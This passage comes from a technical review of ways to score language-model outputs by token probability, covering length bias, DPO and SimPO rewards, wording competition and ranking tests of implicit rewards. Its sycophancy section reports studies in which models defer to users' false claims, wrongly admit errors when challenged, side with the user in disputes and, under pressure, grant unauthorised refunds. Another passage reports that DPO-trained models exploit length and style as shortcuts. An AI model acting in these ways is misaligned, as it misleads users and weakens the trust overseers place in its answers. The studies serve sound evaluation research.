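| LLaMA-2 7B | Probability | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Average | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Ratio | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Averaging raised LLaMA-2's score by 20 points on TruthfulQA and lowered it by 13 on COPA. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports similarly mixed results for the largest GPT-3 model. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on easy school science questions.

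They also suggest why averaging over tokens works. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, so rarer words tend to be split into more tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens would then roughly correct for word frequency as well as length.

The likelihood contrast handles filler better than the average does, because a sign-off that is equally probable with and without the rule adds nothing to the contrast. The contrast still tends to grow with length if the model wrote the response with the rule in its prompt, because each token then adds a KL divergence on average. A rule about tone that adds 0.02 per token would give a contrast of 0.2 after 10 tokens and 2 after 100. If the model wrote the response without the rule, the contrast tends to fall with length instead. Dividing by length would correct for this but dilute the effect of any rule that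 matters in only one place.

The contrast reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it. The most direct evidence is an ablation by Srey and colleagues, in which the contrast between "factually true" and "factually false" had an AUROC of 0.69 with or without dividing by length. Their statements were mostly short, single facts, though, and a test on responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens might give a different result.

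### Why DPO can favour long answers

Training on preference pairs can produce the opposite bias. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter models with DPO on two sets of human preferences. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

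Park and colleagues then measured how much response length explained the variation in the implicit reward. It explained little or nothing for responses from the preference data, but 30% to 46% of the variation for answers that the trained models wrote themselves (a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68). Testing the reward only on the original dataset would therefore not reveal its correlation with length.

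Some of that correlation would probably appear even if the model had learned no preference for length. As with the contrast, each token that the trained model writes adds to the total, here by β times a KL divergence on average, so its longer answers tend to have higher rewards. This makes the reward harder to interpret, though it doesn't explain why the model writes longer answers.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty of α for every token from the reward that training maximises. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

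r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x) + α|y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. The last term accounts for the part of people's preferences that length alone predicts, so the log-ratio no longer has to. With GPT-4 as judge, the penalised models did better than ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of the same average length, by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. That is encouraging, because GPT-4 itself tends to prefer long answers.

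The penalty was less successful at cleaning up the score. The penalised models' log-ratios still correlated strongly with the length of the models' own answers. For a rule such as "answer in one word", a score that rises with length would give lower scores to answers that comply.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, took a different approach and made the average log-probability itself the reward:

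reward = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x)

Without using a reference model, training raises this reward for the preferred response until it exceeds the rejected response's reward by a set margin. The reward divides the sum by length because a long preferred response starts with a lower sum than a short rejected one. Training on the undivided sum would have to inflate the longer response's token probabilities to make up the difference.

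Meng and colleagues tested this by measuring the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 after training on the summed log-probability without a reference model, 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO. DPO's correlation is lower than the first because dividing by the reference model's probability partly offsets length. These figures show how the trained models' average log-probability varies with length, not how DPO's reward does, so they aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues. When SimPO was run without the division by length, the model produced long, repetitive output, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

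DPO doesn't always lengthen a model's answers. When Meng and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using pairs sampled from that model, the answers became about 3% shorter. The doubling that Park and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the model, the data or the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In Park and colleagues' runs, a weaker penalty produced longer answers.

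Later work has mostly treated the length bias as real and tried to correct it. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's objective is sensitive to length. It rewrites the likelihood to separate verbosity from other preferences, which shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, now covering work up to September 2025) still lists length and style as shortcuts that DPO-trained models exploit. It also describes evidence for keeping the reference model, without which training can push some token probabilities to extremes and ruin the output.

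The reference model is also worth keeping when measuring compliance because it helps cancel the low probability of rare words. SimPO has no reference model, and its reward is the average log probability of a response's tokens, so rare words can lower the reward and predictable filler can raise it.

### Wordings that compete for probability

Rare words can distort comparisons between answers' probabilities even when length doesn't. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question asking what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", which has the right meaning but isn't an option. That leaves less for the correct answer, "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option in more common words can score higher. They call this surface form competition.

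Domain conditional PMI divides each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic text, such as "? the answer is:", which cancels much of the effect of rare words. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on commonsense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the method was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the datasets.

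Dividing by each answer's general probability did not consistently give the best results on three datasets, partly because it discards useful information. HellaSwag's wrong answers are often strange regardless of the text before them, and dividing removes that clue. Accuracy there was 53.5%, compared with 57.6% for plain probability. In the easy science questions, the right answer is often a stock phrase, so favoring common wording helps. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the models did no better than always giving the more common answer, with one exception.

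To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. The usual version asks whether "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM" better completes "The bar closed because". The reversed version puts each reason first and scores the same text, "the bar closed", after it. In the usual version, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which is a 55-fold difference in probability between two equally good answers. In the reversed version, "the bar closed" scored about −12 after either one.

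The overall results are less persuasive than the example. If competition were the main problem, reversing the questions should have improved plain probability's accuracy for all eight models. It raised accuracy for four, made no difference for one and lowered it for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Domain conditional PMI scored 89.2% with that model on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the difference to the original questions' more natural phrasing, but some of the gain from PMI may have a different cause.

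*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change the result when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and all other strings share the remaining 0.1. Even if all of those strings were other wordings of the second option, its total would be only 0.4. Free-form responses almost never meet this condition, because any particular response of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability and nearly all the rest belongs to other texts.

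The likelihood contrast makes the same kind of correction as domain conditional PMI, but it removes the rule from the prompt, while domain conditional PMI removes the question. The contrast should cancel more, since the topic stays the same on both sides. The ablation by Srey and colleagues supports this. The log-likelihood of a claim had an AUROC of 0.63 after "factually true" and 0.60 after "factually false", and their difference had 0.69. Using the difference also reduced the calibration error from about 0.29 to 0.14. Subtraction therefore removes something irrelevant, although the experiment doesn't show how much of it was word frequency.

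The effect of phrasing is harder to cancel than that of word frequency. Adding a rule can raise the probability of one compliant wording far more than that of another, as with "No." and "Nope." in the Moon example, and the contrast does not remove that difference. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their PMI method was more accurate on average than plain probability for all eight models, but its accuracy varied more between prompts for seven of them. With the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, the standard deviation was 16.1 points for PMI and 14.9 for plain probability. Averaging over several wordings helps slightly. Srey and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.69 by using five pairs of introductions instead of one.

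### When the correct output is rare

The probability of a text affects whether a model can produce it when a task requires it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. Decoding is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden message is a likely sentence. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a high-probability sequence of words and 13% when it was a low-probability one.

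In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was also more accurate on more probable answers when it decoded Pig Latin, swapped certain words with their neighbours and reversed lists.

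They also compared common tasks with rare variants, such as sorting words in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. At first o1 did about equally well on both. But when every word began with the letter i, which made sorting harder, it did substantially better on alphabetical order. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview and may well do all of these tasks perfectly, but the harder sorting task shows that near-perfect scores can hide a difference between common and rare tasks.

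This makes it harder to correct for word frequency. If a rule calls for unusual output, compliant responses have low probability partly because their wording is rare and partly because the model fails more often. A correction should remove only the first effect, but dividing by a baseline probability corrects for all rarity, including any rarity that would help predict failure.

The follow-up also gives some evidence against using trace length as a sign of uncertainty. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right 100% of the time. With second letters, it was right 99.9% of the time but used far more reasoning tokens. A confidence score based on trace length would have been much lower for the second task, although the accuracy was practically the same.

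### A parallel from grammar

Linguists have faced a similar problem for decades. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but was very improbable when he wrote it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) worked out what a model's probabilities can show in such cases.

They assume that a writer has a message m in mind and either expresses it grammatically or makes an error, with a small error probability ε. Under some further assumptions, the log-probabilities of a grammatical sentence and of a version with one error are approximately

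log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

If two sentences have the same message, subtracting one's log probability from the other's cancels the effect of the message and leaves the effect of the error. This doesn't work when the messages differ. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". GPT-2 likewise gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

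Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and looked for a single threshold to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones, the AUROC was at most 0.75 for all five scores they tried. The two best scores were the average log-probability and one that also subtracts the general frequency of each token. Correcting for length and word frequency therefore isn't enough, because some messages are more common than others even when their words are no more common.

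Critics of this kind of test argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matching one, so a model that understood grammar should be able to do so too. Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts poor separation even for a model that has learned the grammar. Sentences have no maximum length, so any ungrammatical sentence with nonzero probability is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. Likewise, unless a rule limits length, any breach the model could write is more probable than infinitely many compliant responses.

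The likelihood contrast compares the same response under two prompts, whereas Hu and colleagues compare different sentences in the same context. The probability of the message cancels to the extent that it is the same under both prompts, which is an advantage over corrections based on word frequency. It does not cancel when the rule itself makes some messages more likely, as happened with "One word:".

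Many rules also differ from grammar because ordinary text usually breaks them. Hu and colleagues assume that grammatical errors are rare, so a grammatical sentence should be more probable than its ungrammatical twin. But most writers use commas, so a paragraph without any will often be less probable than the same paragraph with them. Adding "use no commas" to the prompt may or may not reverse that order, depending on how well the model follows the instruction. Matched pairs still isolate the effect of the comma, but nobody can assume in advance which version will be more probable.

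*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a way to check whether a probe for grammar is only detecting probability, by training it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probe had relied on probability, its accuracy on new sentences should then fall to chance. The same design would suit probes for compliance, trained on awkward responses that follow the rule and fluent ones that break it.

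### Rules that ask for rare behaviour

The contrast is well suited to rules that require an unusual format. Suppose the rule is to avoid the letter e. To use invented numbers, a stilted reply that obeys might have a log-likelihood of −150 with the rule and −190 without it, while a fluent reply that breaks the rule has −60 and −55. The plain log-likelihood is much higher for the reply that breaks the rule, and dividing by length would probably not help, since each token of the stilted reply is less predictable. Subtracting the log-likelihood without the rule from the one with it gives a contrast of +40 for the compliant reply and −5 for the other. This works only if the model interprets the rule well enough that including it raises the probability of compliant text. The results on rare outputs suggest that the model will often interpret the rule less well, or follow it less reliably, when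 the format is unusual.

The best evidence on unpopular truths is Goel's work on TruthfulQA. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the ratio raised accuracy on questions about misconceptions from 0.33 to 0.73, and on myths and fairytales from 0.14 to 0.71. Over the whole benchmark, using the ratio instead of plain probability corrected 313 wrong answers and made 120 correct answers wrong. Some of those 120 were obvious truths, and on questions such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.29.

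TruthfulQA may also make this method look better than it is. Its questions target popular errors, so an uncommon answer is more likely than usual to be right. Goel noticed that choosing the least common answer from a longer shortlist also improved accuracy, although doing so nearly ignores the question. Goel therefore added COPA and StoryCloze, where the ratio usually helped and otherwise made little difference. A contrast for the rule "be honest" would also have trouble with misconceptions the model has learned as fact, because asking for honesty should not make them less probable.

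The ratio's score for a refusal depends heavily on the comparison prompt. In several TruthfulQA categories where the ratio did badly, the correct answer was often "I have no comment." On questions about misinformation, accuracy dropped from 0.75 to 0.08. A stock refusal suits almost any question, so it is nearly as probable after a bare question mark as after the real question, and its ratio is therefore low. Plain probability instead scores refusals too high. Holtzman and colleagues note that models often give generic answers such as "I don't know" a high probability even when a better answer exists, and most refusals are short, which raises their log-likelihood further.

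A contrast that removes the rule but keeps the question would score refusals more sensibly. If the rule is "decline to give medical advice", the contrast is large when the model would otherwise have answered, because the rule makes "I can't help with that" much more probable, and close to zero when the model would have declined anyway. But a refusal that the rule doesn't require can also score well, since the rule may make the model more likely to decline a harmless question about gym opening hours.

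## Experiments in which the user states an opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to want. It can affect every score in this field, because the prompt contains both the rule and the user's words. Suppose the rule is "correct the user's mistakes" and the user writes, "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is that right?" The user's opinion changes the probability of every possible reply.

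This could make the scores misleading in two ways. If the model tends to defer to the user, "Yes, it's Sydney" will have a high log-likelihood, which looks like confident compliance even though the reply breaks the rule. The self-judgement probability could also be inflated, because a user who asks "You corrected my mistake, didn't you?" may lead the model to put more probability on "yes" whether or not it corrected the mistake.

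### Preference data that favours agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The researchers asked for feedback on texts the user claimed to like or dislike, challenged answers with "Are you sure?", suggested wrong answers, and attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. All the assistants shifted towards the user to some degree. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The poem test is the closest to the rule about correcting mistakes, and the assistants often repeated the false attribution even though they could name the real poet when asked. But the assistants had not been told to correct the user, and the researchers counted answers rather than measuring their probabilities.

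Eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, still adopted the user's answer 15.0% of the time when the user simply repeated it, according to *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026).

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encourage this. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 preference pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, then fitted a regression to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. People also tended to prefer more truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

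A six-point preference for agreement could still have a large effect on an implicit reward. If agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, the Bradley–Terry model gives it an extra reward of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With β at 0.1, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 2.4. In the optimal DPO model, the ratio of the agreeing response's probability to the other's would therefore be about 11 times what it is in the reference model. The implicit reward would be higher for agreement than for an otherwise equally good correction.

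Sharma and colleagues also tested the explicit reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It gave a persuasive response that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but they scored lower on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing responses were unusually hard to outscore because another reward model had picked each one from 4,096 samples. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's prompt, it selected less sycophantic responses, which shows that a rule in the prompt can change such a reward.

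Later work makes the case against preference data look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of a biased reward from that of the training algorithm. All of these studies concern labels and explicit reward models. None measured the implicit reward, though it should inherit any bias in the labels.

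### Confidence before and after a suggestion

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, examined how a user's suggestion affects a model's confidence. They gave open models difficult test questions and asked them to forecast how unfinished conversations would end, for example whether both sides of a negotiation would be satisfied. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. They recorded the probability of the answer's tokens and the model's stated confidence from 1 to 10, then used labelled examples to convert each into a probability that the answer is correct.

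The suggestions had a large effect on accuracy. In the forecasting task, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 was right 62% of the time without a suggestion, 17% with a wrong one and 93% with a right one. The effect was smaller on the test questions, where the same model was right 58% of the time without a suggestion, 42% with a wrong one and 78% with a right one.

The confidence scores nevertheless appeared to improve. When every suggestion in the forecasting task was wrong, the Brier score of the token probabilities fell from 0.286 to 0.186 (lower is better). Sicilia and colleagues explain that a sycophantic model is more consistently right or wrong, so its correctness is easier to predict. Judging by their accuracy figures, this probably accounts for nearly all of the improvement. If all of a model's answers had been given the same probability, with or without a user suggestion, the Brier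 scores would have been about 0.28 and 0.19. The improvement is therefore not evidence that token probabilities can detect a sycophantic answer.

The proposed correction, SyRoUP, also takes into account whether the user made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. Across all kinds of suggestion in the forecasting task, the ordinary conversion of token probabilities explained at most 1.4% of the variation in correctness, while SyRoUP explained between 2.3% and 6.7%. The benefit was less clear when users' stated confidence didn't match how often they were right. A similar correction for compliance would need labelled examples of each kind of user message.

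*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the first route. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 200 trivia questions. The user then told the model that its answer was wrong and proposed a plausible but incorrect alternative, and the model answered again. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44% on the 195 questions that had all the scores. The likelihood in this table is averaged over the answer's tokens.

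| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |

Likelihood and P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones equally well before the user objected. Afterwards, likelihood lost most of this ability, as the first route predicts, while P(True) worked as well as before. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the model, when asked, put little probability on its new answer being true.

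Just asking the model to answer again can inflate likelihood in a conversation, as agreement with the user does. It raised the average likelihood by 0.14, although accuracy fell slightly. Tran attributes the rise to the model repeating itself fluently. A high likelihood late in a conversation may therefore mean only that the answer is already in the prompt.

Tran describes these results as exploratory, and the table covers one fairly small model and short factual answers. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) also found that calibration got worse under persuasion. According to Tran, it also showed that likelihood can rise when an answer changes from right to wrong. Training a model to be sycophantic seems to harm calibration less. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), such training raised the ECE of answer-letter probabilities by only 0.006,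 which could easily be chance, though the training was limited.

Some change in confidence is reasonable, because another person's opinion can be evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compares the size of the change with what Bayes' rule requires. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. After opposing advice, Gemma's answer probabilities moved 2.58 times as far as they should have, which in this example would mean a fall to 37%. After supporting advice, they moved only 1.1 times as far as they should have. The advice didn't come from the user, so the overreaction to disagreement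 may not be only a tendency to please users.

### Leading questions about compliance

There is less evidence for the second route. Tran's P(True) results count against it, but in those experiments the user argued about the fact and did not tell the model what to say about its own performance.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on a set of tasks on legal texts to see whether the wording of a question draws them towards agreement. In English, changing "valid or void?" to "Is this clause valid?" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, whereas people tend to lean towards "yes". Asking "Did the response follow the rule?" might therefore lower P(True) instead of raising it.

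However, all five models said "no" less often, by 7% to 38%, when asked the more leading "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" than when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Braun warns that "no" is ambiguous in reply to a negative question, and found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

The order of the options matters too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A, so the experimenters showed every question in both orders. Heo and colleagues' version of P(True) always made "(A)" the compliant option, so a model with Gemma's bias would rate nearly everything as compliant. Swapping the options and averaging the two results could counter this with only one more query.

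A false hint can also change a verdict on finished work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judge that could inspect a database to check whether another model had moved the data correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. With a false "expert" note in its prompt, it again confirmed all 200 rows but gave a score of 0.70 and failed the work. This task is much closer to judging compliance than a trivia quiz is, but it is a single example, and the score was not a token probability.

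### Removing or reversing the opinion

One proposed check for sycophancy is to score the same response again without the user's opinion:

log π(y | x, c, opinion) − log π(y | x, c)

This is the likelihood contrast with the user's opinion in place of the rule. A response can have a positive difference without deferring to the user, as in these invented log-likelihoods for the question about Australia. In the second column, the user asks for the capital without suggesting one.

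| Response | With "I think it's Sydney" | Without the opinion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's Sydney." | −1.5 | −9.0 | +7.5 |
| "No, it's Canberra." | −1.2 | −8.0 | +6.8 |
| "It's Canberra." | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The first reply defers to the user and the second corrects the user, but the difference is nearly the same for both, because a model rarely opens with "Yes" or "No" unless there is a claim to accept or reject. If the rule were "correct the user's mistakes", the check would flag exactly the responses that follow it.

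Comparing two answers at the point where they diverge avoids this problem. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) subtracts the other option's raw score from that of the option that agrees with the user, then subtracts the same difference computed without the user's opinion. The result is zero if the opinion had no effect on the choice. This works for multiple-choice questions, but a long response may defer to the user in many places or only in tone.

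*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports the most careful test of reversal. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over dirty dishes, and included both sides' accounts in every prompt. They changed only which account the user claimed as "my side" and which came first. The model had to answer "You" or "Them", and they used the probabilities of those words to calculate the log-odds that it would side with a given party.

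When a party was presented as the user, the log-odds in that party's favour rose by 16.1 on average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 9.3 for GPT-4.1. A rise of 9.3 multiplies the odds by about 11,000. The accounts stayed the same, so new evidence in the text can't explain the shift.

Christian and Mazor then added an instruction not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour. This comes close to a test of rule-following, since a model that followed the instruction would show no shift. Qwen's shift stayed above 11. GPT-4.1's went from +9.3 to −5.9, so it now favoured the other party. The instruction changed the log-odds by about 15 without producing compliance. The test measures behaviour over pairs of prompts, so it can't give a compliance score for a single response.

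In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) also reversed the user's opinion, but they counted one-word answers instead of reading token probabilities, so their method works on closed models. When choosing the better of two responses, Mistral Large 3 picked the first one about 22 times as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the least affected model on that task, the ratio was about 1.8. In this study too, an instruction not to be sycophantic made some models worse.

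If a model's answer changes when the user's opinion is removed or reversed, the model may have treated the opinion as evidence or simply deferred to the user. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) adds a third version of the prompt, which attributes the same opinion to someone else. Any further shift when the opinion is the user's is a better measure of sycophancy. *BASIL* used probabilities that the models stated in words, but the same comparison would work with token probabilities.

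The experiment needs little extra computation, with one more scoring run to remove the opinion and another to reverse it or attribute it to someone else. Editing the prompts is harder. In a related experiment on race and gender bias, Christian and Mazor let models rewrite the prompts themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of its rewritten prompts and Qwen in 78%. An opinion in a long conversation would be even harder to remove, because the model's earlier replies may already reflect it. Asking the model to imagine not knowing something is no substitute for removing it, because in the same experiment that instruction moved the answers further from those the models gave when they really lacked the information.

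According to *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), studies of assistants that must follow a company's policy under user pressure count how often the pressure succeeds, for example in obtaining an unauthorised refund. None of the experiments above scored a complete response to a written rule with and without the user's opinion. A direct test would score the same response under four prompts, containing the rule, the opinion, both or neither. This would show whether the opinion weakens the rule's effect on the response's score, but not whether the response followed the rule.

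## Ranking tests of the implicit reward

Implicit rewards for different prompts have no common zero, so researchers usually test them by ranking accuracy. They hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the preferred response gets the higher reward, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

Ranking tests usually compare the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Both can start from the same language model and minimise the same loss, which falls as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's. They differ only in how they score a response. The explicit model takes the hidden representation at the end of the response, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. The implicit reward adds up log-ratios of token probabilities. This difference affects which new responses the two rank correctly.

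### New prompts and new responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit rewards on three preference datasets, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. On the reward's own dataset, neither kind had an advantage, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90%. Across the five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

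Changing the dataset affected accuracy much more than changing the kind of reward. For example, after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better responses, Gemma-2B's implicit reward ranked 74.8% of the held-out pairs correctly, but only 62.0% of the pairs from other datasets. The explicit reward model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 65.6%. Ranking accuracy on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another for either kind of reward.

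The implicit reward sometimes beat the explicit model. With Gemma-2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it scored about a point higher on UltraFeedback. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. After training on either of the other two datasets, the explicit model won on RewardBench by 6 or 7 points.

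In two further experiments with Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues tested new prompts and new responses separately. In the first, they trained on TL;DR, a dataset of people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used responses from Llama 3 models, with GPT-4 choosing the better ones. The implicit reward was less accurate in both.

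These differences can affect later training. The researchers used each reward to pick the best and worst of a model's own responses, then trained the model on those pairs for two more rounds. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Ranking by likelihood instead of the ratio

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested how often preference-trained models made the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. It reports much worse results, but they don't measure the implicit reward, because the probabilities were not divided by the reference model's. Most models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On one dataset, four models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, ranked only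 40% to 42% correctly by total log-likelihood and 53% or 54% by the average per token. The totals are probably worse than guessing because preferred responses tend to be longer.

This is a test of the sequence log-likelihood. To see how it can disagree with the implicit reward, let c be the log of how many times more probable the rejected response is than the preferred one under the reference model. Let m be the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Rearranging the definition gives

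log [ π(preferred) / π(rejected) ] = m/β − c

The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly if m is above 0, but the likelihood does so only if m is above βc. Suppose β is 0.1 and c is 50, which is quite possible if the preferred response is a hundred tokens longer. If training brings m to 1, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but the likelihood does not. Training has made the preferred response about 22,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one, but it is still less probable than the rejected one by a factor of e⁴⁰.

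DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(m), which starts at 0.69, when the trained and reference models are identical. In this example, the loss is 0.31 when m is 1, and it must fall below 0.007 before the likelihood ranks the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues prove the general version of this threshold. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and found that when its held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

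After DPO, a model's plain likelihood still mostly reflects how probable the responses were before training. Reading the learned preferences from it requires subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood, which is difficult when a developer releases only the final model.

### How training can lower the reward of a paraphrase

Even with the right reference model, the implicit reward has a weakness that Razin and colleagues traced to how a language model assigns probabilities. Making one answer more probable leaves less probability for the others, including those that say the same thing in different words.

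Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and there are four possible one-token replies. In the training pair, "Yes" is preferred to "No". If training changes only the last layer, one small step raises the raw score of "Yes" by one unit, lowers that of "No" by one unit and leaves the other two unchanged. The table shows the effect on each reply, using invented probabilities. The two reward columns have different scales, so only the signs and the comparisons within a column matter.

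| Reply | Role in training | Probability before | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | preferred | 0.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| "Certainly" | none | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| "No" | rejected | 0.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| "Never" | none | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

After the step, softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1 again by subtracting the average change in raw score, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, from every log-probability. "Certainly" therefore loses reward, although it means the same as "Yes". "Never" loses the same amount, so training on this pair doesn't change how the implicit reward ranks "Certainly" against "Never".

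The explicit model works from hidden representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Its reward for a new response ȳ changes by

Δr(ȳ) = ηg · ⟨h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and h is the hidden representation of a prompt with its response. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is large when two representations are alike. The learning rate η sets the step size, and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. In the table, each representation has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.8 with the reply of similar meaning and 0.1 with the two of opposite meaning. "Certainly" therefore gains 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

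For the implicit reward, the change depends on every token of the new response and every token of the training pair:

Δr(ȳ) ≈ ηgβ² · Σₖ [ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁺) · ⟨hₖ, hₗ⁺⟩ − Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁻) · ⟨hₖ, hₗ⁻⟩ ]

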